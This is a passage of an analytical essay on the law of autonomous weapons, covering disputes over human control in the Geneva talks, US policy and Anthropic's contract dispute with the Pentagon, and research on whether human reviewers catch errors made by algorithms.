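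Sari is right that the commander cannot identify an unknown radar before the munitions find it, but in the desert this may not matter much. If the commander has good reason to believe that every radar the munitions could attack belongs to the enemy's air defences, then whichever one they find will be a lawful target. And if the most harmful possible strike would not be excessive, none of the others would be either. One judgement about all the possible strikes can therefore cover each of them, provided the facts do not change.

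This reasoning fails where lawful and unlawful targets look alike or change quickly. Sari contrasts Harpy with a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided munition that compares camera images with features it has learned for each type of target. The hypothetical weapon would search an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery, rank those it found and track one until it struck. The learned features are only a proxy for what makes a vehicle a lawful target, so a commander would find it much harder to rule out every mistake in advance than with Harpy.

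Sari's three options do not help much with the clinic either. If the munition has only a radar seeker, it cannot send back a picture of the building, assess the risk to patients or recognise a reason to break off the attack. The commander would have to rely on other surveillance and a way to recall the munition, or on strict limits set before launch, much as the ICRC recommends.

Sari and the ICRC differ more over weapons with better sensors. Sari reads the duty to do "everything feasible" as requiring human involvement if people could verify a target more reliably than the machine, other things being equal. But if involving people would slow the attack so much that almost no military advantage remained, he would let an army delegate all four tasks to a machine capable of performing them. The people who planned the attack would still bear the legal duty. The ICRC, however, holds that people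 must determine that the attack is lawful, not merely answer for a machine's assessment.

### Weapons aimed at people

The desert attack is relatively easy to judge because a military radar usually remains a lawful target for a long time. A person's status, by contrast, can change within seconds. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Soldiers may attack him as a participant in the fighting if he is stealing them to help the enemy, but not if he wants to sell them for his own profit, even though the theft would look the same on camera.

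Surrender is also difficult to recognise. A soldier who bends to put down his rifle may move like one preparing to fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France understand it as surrender, but the United States and Canada only as an offer to negotiate. A wounded soldier may lie still or wave incoherently. The law protects him once he is out of the fight, whatever uniform he wears. The ICRC warns that a swarm unable to recognise such people could leave no survivors, and that using it might violate the ban on denying quarter.

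The ICRC concludes that it is hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. This does not quite mean that existing law forbids every such weapon, and Heyns's example of one that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might still be lawful in some circumstances. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to ban weapons designed or used to target people, much as the 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel landmines but not anti-vehicle ones. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the group's draft contained no such ban and had dropped an earlier provision restricting targets to objects that are military by nature.

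Better technology would weaken part of the argument. A machine might one day recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened soldier. On Sari's analysis, its assessment at the moment of the strike could then help satisfy the duty to verify. On the ICRC's analysis, a better sensor would help much less, because the commander must judge before launch and cannot know which people the weapon will encounter or what they will be doing. Whether engineers could ever make these weapons lawful for general use therefore depends partly on when verification takes place.

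### Whether existing law is enough

Russia opposes any new restrictions on autonomous weapons. At a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that international humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions. He added that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own methods of human control.

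Part of this position has a good legal case behind it. The existing rules apply to new technology and already prohibit a commander from launching munitions whose effects she cannot anticipate or limit. Even the ICRC, which wants a new treaty, says that a rigorous Article 36 review should lead a state to many of the limits the ICRC wants that treaty to contain. A government that ignores the existing rules may also ignore a treaty or never join it.

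The ICRC says that states draw different conclusions from the same rules. The ICRC and Sari themselves disagree about whether Article 57 allows a machine to make part of the legal assessment. One government could therefore ban a weapon that another approves, with each believing that it had followed Article 57.

States faced a similar problem with landmines. They restricted them in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996, even though the general rules on distinction already applied. Most of them then decided that restrictions were not enough for anti-personnel mines and banned those in 1997. This history shows why governments may want a specific rule for a weapon that the general law already covers, but it does not prove that autonomous weapons need a ban.

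Existing law is fairly clear about four munitions searching for radars in an empty desert for two hours, but much less clear about weapons that look for people or for vehicles in a town. The case for new rules is therefore stronger for those weapons.

### Police use of force

Police officers work under stricter rules than soldiers. In war, a soldier may generally shoot an enemy fighter who poses no immediate threat, unless the fighter has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. Under human rights law, the police may use force against a person only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The force must be proportionate, and the police must take precautions to avoid using it and account for it afterwards. The ICRC believes that using anti-personnel autonomous weapons for law enforcement would probably violate these requirements.

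A police officer who sees a man holding a knife in a car park has to consider whether he is threatening anyone and whether she could talk to him, keep her distance or wait for help. If he drops the knife a second later, she has to reconsider. A weapon programmed to recognise people with knives might identify him perfectly even if there were no lawful reason to fire.

Proportionality also means something different in policing. In war, an attacker weighs harm to civilians against military advantage and does not count the death of the enemy fighter. A police officer must weigh harm to the suspect against the danger the suspect poses. A weapon that met the law of war's standard for attacking fighters could therefore be unlawful for police to use.

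Soldiers sometimes do police work too, such as controlling a protest in an occupied town. Before an army moved an autonomous weapon there from the front line, somebody would have to establish which body of law applied, even if the army had used the weapon lawfully against enemy fighters. Systems that act only against objects are easier to justify. If police use one to bring down a drone over an airport, they are not using force directly against a person, though they still have to consider where the drone will fall.

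## Human control of weapons: what the competing formulas require

Existing law does not make clear how much of an attack a person must judge herself, or when. Since 2012 the US military, campaigners and the states meeting in Geneva have each tried to settle this with a short formula. The formulas are similar, but governments have argued for years over one adjective or the order of two nouns, because the wording could affect which weapons they may use.

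The example of a small attack drone shows how the formulas differ. Its operator watches a video feed, sees an army truck loaded with rockets, marks it on her screen and orders an attack. Jamming cuts the radio link with ninety seconds of flight left. Software on the drone keeps following the truck by its shape and movement and steers towards it, but the operator can no longer see the truck or call off the strike.

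The drone may hit the truck on an open road. But the truck might stop beside a crowded bus, and the operator would have called off the attack if she had seen the bus. Or the truck might drive under a bridge and two similar trucks might come out, leaving the software to select which one to hit.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty rule on weapons reviews, put forward "meaningful human control" in 2013. It wanted people to control each attack, and later that year it set out three requirements. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have enough information about the target area, why a particular object was chosen and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who plan and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

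The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude an operator who presses a button whenever a computer prompts her to. Campaigners have since emphasised that she must also understand the weapon. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), which the campaign coalition delivered in Geneva, called users' "functional understanding" of a weapon a key component of meaningful human control.

The drone's operator meets the 2013 requirements fairly well while the truck is on the open road. She chose the truck, knew why it was a target and ordered the strike. She also needs to know what the software will do without a link, including how long it will keep searching if it loses sight of the truck.

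The crowded bus is a harder case, because many supporters of the standard also want people to be able to stop an attack. If people must be able to stop it at every moment, the drone fails the standard as soon as its link goes down, but so does an ordinary guided missile that nobody can recall. If people must only keep the risk small, ninety seconds without a link on an empty road may be acceptable, while thirty minutes over a town may not be. Either reading fits the phrase. The drone probably fails on both readings at the bridge, because no person chose between the two trucks.

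### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires the designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Sari cited the 2023 version in 2026, so it seems to have been current then.

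The US formula calls for "appropriate" human judgment and leaves out the word "control". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government said that human judgment does not require a person to control the weapon manually, but does require broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it. The appropriate level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the particular function. A commander could therefore exercise enough judgment by choosing an area of sea and a two-hour period, without seeing the ship that the weapon attacks.

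The directive's procedures are more specific than its formula. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces field them, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need. Some weapons don't need the review, including supervised systems that defend bases and ships against very fast or massed attacks. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask for further instructions.

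The directive also addresses lost radio links. It treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it attacks only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon is on an uncrewed aircraft and communications fail, it must not select and attack a target that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The drone may therefore still hit the marked truck on the open road.

This rule gives the people in the bus no protection, because the target has not changed. Designers could program the drone to break off the attack when other vehicles come close, but the directive does not expressly require this. The operator must still follow the law of war, so she should have considered before attacking whether the truck was likely to reach a crowded place within ninety seconds.

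If the drone's software is designed to find the same truck at the bridge but picks the wrong one, the department could call this a malfunction in a semi-autonomous weapon. If it is designed to attack whichever rocket truck it finds, the drone is selecting its own target and would normally need senior approval.

The directive is an internal policy, so a defence secretary can change it without Congress's approval. A law passed in December 2023 requires the department to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change. Another, passed a year later, requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The department can still relax the policy, but these laws make it harder to do so unnoticed.

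### The December draft and its five measures

States in Geneva tried to combine the two ideas. The expert group's December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", so people would have to assess an attack and be able to act on their assessment. "Context-appropriate" left room for disagreement about when people must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* covered an earlier consultation at which the chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked whether people always needed direct control while a weapon selected and engaged a target, or could sometimes control it indirectly beforehand.

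What made this formula more demanding than the American one was a list of measures that states "should" take. According to the CCW GGE on LAWS, they should:

- operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations and due regard for ethics;
- make sure the people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make on its own;
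- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission;
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself;
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The drone could satisfy this list without a working radio link. A timer that disarms the drone after two minutes would meet the fourth measure, since the draft allowed a self-deactivation mechanism in place of a human command. The timer would limit how long the drone could search for the truck, but it would not protect the people in the bus from a strike at ninety seconds.

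In the bridge example, a drone that turns from one rocket truck to another has changed its mission if the operator ordered it to destroy the first truck, but not if she ordered it to destroy any rocket truck on the road. This is a problem for the third measure, because a commander could comply by setting very broad parameters. Only the limits on targets, time and area would then restrain her.

### The order of two words

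By the final session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair was proposing to replace "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Israel said that the original phrase, read as a single concept, suggested that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Israel wanted the text to recognise that people also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it.

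Pakistan objected that with "human" placed only before "judgment", readers might conclude that a machine could control itself. It also thought judgment should come first, because people must decide what the law requires before they can make a weapon comply. The United Kingdom supported the new order, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force needs.

A more substantial dispute concerned what must happen after a person judges an attack lawful. The chair's proposed sentence allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use would comply with the law. Pakistan feared that this determination might be enough by itself, so that a commander who had acted carefully would have done her duty whatever the weapon could do next. Pakistan distinguished such care from capacity, by which it meant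 the power to act on one's judgment.

The drone's operator may have been careful, since the road was empty when she ordered the attack. After the jamming, she cannot act on anything new. Ireland had proposed that people must remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which it considered impossible for an air-defence system that must react within seconds.

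Norway replied to Singapore that people need the capacity to apply a judgment only when the law requires them to make one. If the law requires a single judgment before launch, they need only be able to set the weapon's limits at that point. But the duty to take constant care may require them to reassess an attack when circumstances change, and then they must be able to apply the new judgment. This reading is sensible, but it depends on when the law requires someone, or something, to check the target, and Sari and the ICRC disagree about that.

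The ICRC took a position closer to Singapore's than its support for human control might suggest. It said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Israel went further and denied that the law requires a human determination for each use. It wanted the text to require a lawful outcome without specifying how to reach it.

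Delegations also disagreed about whether all the measures were required. The ICRC regarded them all as a minimum, although the details would vary with the weapon. Canada did not consider them cumulative obligations, and Israel called them practical tools that might help in some circumstances. If Israel is right, a state could use the drone with no time limit and still claim to have followed the text, as long as the strike was lawful.

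### What survived into the final report

The week after the group adopted its report, the chair told diplomats that the report required control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the international law that applies in armed conflict, and explained how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that people could exercise control directly or indirectly. The adopted text therefore no longer gives much support to the view that a person must supervise every attack as it happens.

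The measures fared less well than the principle.

| Measure in the December draft | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Human legal assessment, with regard for ethics | The general requirement of human judgment stayed, but the reference to ethics went |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Under discussion in the last week, with no deletion reported by the chair, France or Human Rights Watch |
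| Limit on the number of attacks | Missing from the chair's wording in the last week; Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for its return |
| No self-modified mission parameters | Absent from the final report, according to France |
| Deactivation or self-destruction | In the draft at the start of the last week, with no deletion reported by the chair, France or Human Rights Watch |
| Restriction to military objects | Already gone by August, according to the ICRC |

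At the same United Nations meeting, Italy said the report still contained measures that made the concepts concrete, while Panama regretted the loss of some practical guidance on applying them. Both can be right if negotiators kept a shorter or weaker list of measures.

The rule on mission parameters seems to have been in doubt until the end. Hours before adoption, Turkey put on record that a provision then numbered 36(d) did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters a person had authorised. France later listed limits on self-modified parameters among the missing elements. Negotiators may have deleted the rule that night or kept a version that France thought too weak to count. Israel had argued that lawful updates within preset limits might not each need a person's approval, and had wanted to forbid only changes that would violate the law of war.

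On 1 September, Human Rights Watch urged states to keep all these measures. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) also defended the draft's requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. After the session, it reported that the final text no longer included these four terms or the references to ethical considerations and to design and development. It blamed states including Russia and the United States for weakening widely supported provisions.

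Losing the four terms matters because people cannot control effects they cannot predict. If the drone's software follows the right truck in nine tests out of ten, the operator needs to know when it is likely to fail. The chair said the report still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of a weapon in different circumstances. That preserves some of the idea, but an unreliable weapon may still meet the requirement if people understand that it is unreliable.

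Human Rights Watch also complained that the text now covered only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. The chair described the scope as international law applicable in armed conflict, which is somewhat wider than humanitarian law. Norway had pointed out that similar American wording would include human rights law to the extent that it applies during a conflict.

The chair himself also deleted a paragraph from the December draft, which said that states should not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. But "should" risked making existing obligations look optional, so he left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

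### Which weapons the report covers

These provisions apply only to weapons that fit the report's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system. Paragraph 25 describes such a system as weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator stepping in. The attack must also result in loss of life.

Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained that the words about capability also apply to this last condition. A munition designed to destroy radars would therefore count if it could kill the crew, even if an army used it against an unstaffed radar. According to a United Nations transcript, the group had rejected proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function.

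Sari criticised the paragraph in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts had referred to "functionally integrated" components, which he took to mean parts that a weapon needs to operate, such as a missile's launcher. On that reading, the phrase would leave out a military weather station that sends useful data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The words "operating together" could describe a much looser connection.

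Modern forces often link many sensors, computers and weapons in a network. One sensor may find a target, another may confirm it and any of several weapons may strike, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Sari concluded that it may not be possible to say in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. Because the paragraph refers to capability, it might also cover equipment that could contribute to an attack, even if it does not. A state might then have to legally review a surveillance aircraft as part of a weapon. Sari found it unclear whether the group intended this.

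The chair responded to such concerns by saying that the new wording meant the same as the old and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. He may have intended that, but governments that want a narrow definition and governments that want a broad one can now both find support in the text. A definition limited to single machines would miss networks of machines that select targets together, so Sari's reading is not necessarily a reason to reject the paragraph.

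The chair recorded that a "specific group of targets" in the paragraph means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon only a category, such as rocket trucks, and it determines which to attack, the weapon falls within the definition. By the same reasoning, a drone that can only follow the one truck its operator marked should fall outside it. The report would then give the people in the bus no added protection, though the ordinary law of war would still protect them.

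A drone that can choose another truck after losing the first one probably counts as autonomous, even on a mission where it never does so. Its users would need to exercise control and human judgment, but could do this indirectly by restricting where and for how long it may search. Two drones that perform the same strike in the same way could therefore come under different provisions if only one of them can choose another target.

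### Who decides how much control is enough

The report does not bind states, and some governments joined the consensus only after stating that they thought it changed little. In its reservation, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard. Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it said that even the paragraphs with the word "must" apply to each state only as far as its existing obligations go. It also denied that accepting the text meant accepting these rules as customary international law, and it rejected any use of the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty.

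Russia considers human control important but would let each state decide how to exercise it. One army could require an operator to confirm the target just before impact, another could treat approval of the software years earlier as enough, and both could report that humans were in control. Austria warned that many different national interpretations might undermine international law.

Russia and Turkey are right that no single procedure suits both a missile-defence gun and a drone used to hunt trucks, and the ICRC also accepts that the details must vary. But if each state also decides whether its own procedure is adequate, the word "control" gives other states almost no basis for objecting. The United States viewed the result more favourably. It called the paragraphs on control and human judgment a critical advance in the group's thinking, though it wanted more time to work out how the existing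 rules apply.

According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, supported negotiating a binding instrument. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that at their November conference the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and "any lawful use"

If states will not agree to limits stricter than existing law, a supplier might still impose them by contract. Anthropic, the American company that develops the AI model Claude, tried this with the US military. Its terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts, and the department demanded that Anthropic drop both exclusions.

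Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in late February. He supported partially autonomous weapons of the kind used in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove necessary for national defence. But he argued that current AI models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no person involved, and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He said the company had offered to work with the department on improving reliability.

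The department answered that it had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement. But it said the armed forces, not a company, were responsible for deciding which lawful operations to carry out. This is a serious argument about democratic government. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not dispute the meaning of "fully autonomous" during a battle.

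Still, the department's two statements are not entirely consistent. If it never intended to use such weapons, the exclusion would have restricted it little in practice. It evidently wanted to make that decision itself and to remain free to change it.

"Lawful use" is a sufficient limit only if the law contains the restriction people want. The law clearly forbids a weapon so unreliable that nobody can direct it at a military objective, so a proper legal review should catch the worst of the failures that worried Amodei. But the law does not clearly require a person to judge each attack, as the arguments in Geneva show. The department reviews its own weapons, so a supplier that agrees to any lawful use accepts the department's answer to a disputed legal question, usually without seeing the evidence.

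OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department soon after Anthropic's refusal. The published wording allows all lawful purposes and says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The condition therefore adds little where none of these requires it. However, OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so a later weakening of Directive 3000.09 would not loosen the limit. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud, so a drone that has lost its radio link could not use them.

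Anthropic's exclusion would probably have allowed software that follows the marked truck, because a person chose the target. It would have prohibited a drone that hunts for rocket trucks by itself. "Any lawful use" would permit both if the department's lawyers considered the attacks lawful.

After the refusal, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the department had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably retaliated against the company for criticising it in public.

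On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation. These orders left Anthropic excluded from defence contracts but able to work with other agencies while the litigation continued. The litigation concerned the government's power to punish a supplier that insists on its own limits, so neither court had to decide whether the law permits fully autonomous weapons or how much human control they need.

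### Writing a formula into American law

Congress could settle the matter for the US military by statute, which would bind the department whatever its contracts said. The AI Guardrails Act, which Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced in March 2026, would bar the department from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or to launch nuclear weapons. The first prohibition would be firmer than "appropriate levels of human judgment", because a later secretary could not rewrite it. But, as with the drone at the bridge, it would be unclear whether authorising an attack on one truck also authorises an attack on another that the software mistakes for it.

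An earlier bill, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous AI Act, used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control". Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced it with colleagues in 2023. It would have denied federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that is not under such control, which it defined as human control over the selection and engagement of targets and over the time, place and manner of use. The jammed drone might not meet that definition even on the open road, since nobody controls the last ninety seconds of the attack. Congress did not pass the bill, but in December 2024 it adopted a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

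## Whether human reviewers catch a machine's errors

Legislators who require a person to approve a refusal or an attack usually expect that person to notice when the machine is wrong. If reviewers seldom do, an agency or an army can comply with the law every time and still act on the machine's errors. This objection does not apply to every argument for human judgement, since someone who wants a person to decide for the sake of dignity might accept a few more mistakes. But governments mostly defend oversight as a safeguard against mistakes, so it matters whether reviewers catch them.

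### Green's review of 41 policies

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviews 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials are free to disagree with the software, and seven call for human involvement that is "meaningful". Green concludes that people cannot reliably provide any of these forms of oversight.

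Some of his evidence concerns people who trust a machine too much. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition cameras judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges made the opposite mistake with software that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, frequently overriding its recommendations to release people. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

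Green was also sceptical of the usual remedies. In several experiments, explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it. He attributed part of the problem to the task itself, because agencies adopt software that predicts better than their staff and then ask those staff to check its predictions.

Green's second complaint is that these policies make bad systems look acceptable. A legislature that would not let an unreliable program decide alone may allow it if an official has to sign the result, and the official may then take the blame when the program fails. His main example is the *Loomis* judgment, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges see a secret risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. Green argued that there is no reason to show judges the score unless it may change a sentence,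 and that if it may, the court had not dealt with its own doubts about the score.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose a benefits agency's software makes 10,000 decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. A caseworker reviews them all and catches 30% of the errors, which corrects 60 decisions and leaves 140 wrong. But she also overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which creates 294 new errors. The agency ends up with 434 wrong decisions, more than twice as many as the software made alone.

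Even a seemingly careful reviewer who overturns only 3% of correct decisions introduces many errors, because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. If she catches 60 errors, she must overturn fewer than 60 correct decisions, or about one in 160, to reduce the total number of errors.

The result changes with the software, the reviewer and the choice of files.

| Situation | Wrong before review | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong after review |
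|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reviews everything | 200 | 60 | 294 | 434 |
| She reviews everything, but the software is much worse | 2,000 | 600 | 240 | 1,640 |
| A better reviewer catches 70% and overturns 0.5% | 200 | 140 | 49 | 109 |
| She reviews only 550 appeals, 150 of them justified | 200 | 45 | 12 | 167 |

The same caseworker does harm when she reviews good software's decisions but helps when she reviews bad software's, so an agency that improves its program may need to change how it reviews the results. Appeals also help her, because people who know that a refusal is wrong are more likely to complain, and a larger share of the cases she sees are then real errors. But appeals don't help the 50 people in the example who were wrongly refused and never appealed.

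Counting errors also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are proposed air strikes, 200 of them unlawful, and the reviewer can only cancel strikes. With the same error rates, she prevents 60 unlawful strikes and cancels 294 lawful ones. She introduces more errors than she corrects, but an army usually loses an opportunity when a lawful strike is cancelled, whereas an unlawful strike may kill a family. A poor reviewer can therefore be worth having if most of her errors are the less harmful kind.

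### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct.

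Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from AI, people with the least background in AI had a 20% chance of switching, compared with 25% for those who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn took this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But their measure of how much people relied on advice includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one, so it doesn't show how often the advice misled them.

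In 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave 236 West Point cadets the same task used in the earlier survey and compared them with 702 survey respondents of similar age and education (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the survey respondents 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates of this rate were about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the survey respondents.

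The researchers also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates their distrust. The total used for that percentage is close to the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

The cadets' results are encouraging for armies and count against any claim that people simply obey machines, but the researchers could not show that military training caused the difference. The task was also easier than most real reviews because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, which tends to make people think for themselves. A clerk usually sees the machine's recommendation first. The experiment also could not test whether people overlook a danger because the machine gives no warning.

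Officials may also follow advice selectively. In three Dutch experiments reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared advice from an algorithm with identical advice from a human expert and found no general tendency to defer more to the algorithm. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whatever its source. The researchers did not find this pattern among 1,345 civil servants tested soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, and they suspected that the scandal had made officials more alert. If so, a reviewer's prejudices may matter as much as her trust in machines, but she can learn to guard against them.

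The broadest evidence comes from studies that pool many experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people working alone, which means the average person with AI outperformed roughly 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

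The same researchers had found a similar pattern in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), which mostly covered older kinds of AI. The advantage of combining people with AI over people alone was 0.64, and the shortfall against whichever of the two did better alone was 0.23. The problem has therefore persisted with language models. In decision tasks, the newer AI systems tended to beat people working alone, so an agency that adds a human reviewer to such a system may well make its decisions less accurate.

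The results behind these averages vary a lot, and most people in the experiments were using AI to do a task, not checking its work for errors. Vaccaro and colleagues also had AI agents select the papers and extract the numbers, and checked only small samples themselves. They found that explanations went with larger gains over people working alone. This seems to contradict Green, but explanations could produce the same result by making people trust a good system more, without helping them spot its mistakes.

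### Child-welfare staff who overrode faulty scores

The best counterexample to Green comes from real work at a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's staff decide which reports to investigate, and software gives them a risk score for each case. For a time, a fault made the software miscalculate some of its inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low.

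De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared decisions on these cases with the scores the software should have shown. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, staff could look up the correct information about a family's history in the county's records.

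That access probably mattered most, because it gave the staff a source of information that the fault had not affected, so they could notice that a score did not fit the family. A caseworker who sees only a disability claimant's points and total can check the addition, but she needs another source, such as the claimant's letter, to discover that the form has no question about falls.

The hotline study shows that experienced staff can catch a machine's errors under ordinary working conditions. It covers only one hotline, so it doesn't show that reviewers usually succeed, and Green mentioned it as an exception to a discouraging pattern.

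### Patriot and Lavender

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the accidents began with errors in the system's automated tracking and in the electronic identification meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from missiles. Units also habitually relied on the automated settings. The crews saw the aircraft only as symbols on a screen, so they had little basis for challenging a mistaken identification.

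Distrusting the machine can also lead to errors. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule telling crews to doubt the computer might have saved the airmen in 2003, but it would not have helped the passengers on Flight 655.

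Accounts conflict over how carefully people checked the output of Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 reported, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that staff spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked before approving an attack, mostly to confirm the target was a man. The Israeli army denied that it let a machine pick people to attack. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to verify each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by The Washington Post, think the claim that decisions took seconds was probably wrong. They attribute the outcomes to how much certainty commanders required before an attack.

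These accounts suggest different failures. If officers spent 20 seconds checking only the target's sex, they could not have noticed that Lavender had confused him with someone else, and spending longer on that check would not have helped. If commanders instead accepted a high risk of misidentification, an analyst could have followed the rules carefully and still approved attacks on the wrong people. Better training against automation bias would not fix that, because the rules themselves would be at fault.

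### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had hit the school with two cruise missiles. The mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Another United Nations communication cited at least 168 deaths.

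Press accounts of the Pentagon's unpublished investigation largely agree that the error came from outdated military records, which still listed the building as part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed and recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Just Security wrote that officers reportedly produced the coordinates from the outdated record without checking it against current images. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using such old intelligence showed the military had not taken all feasible precautions.

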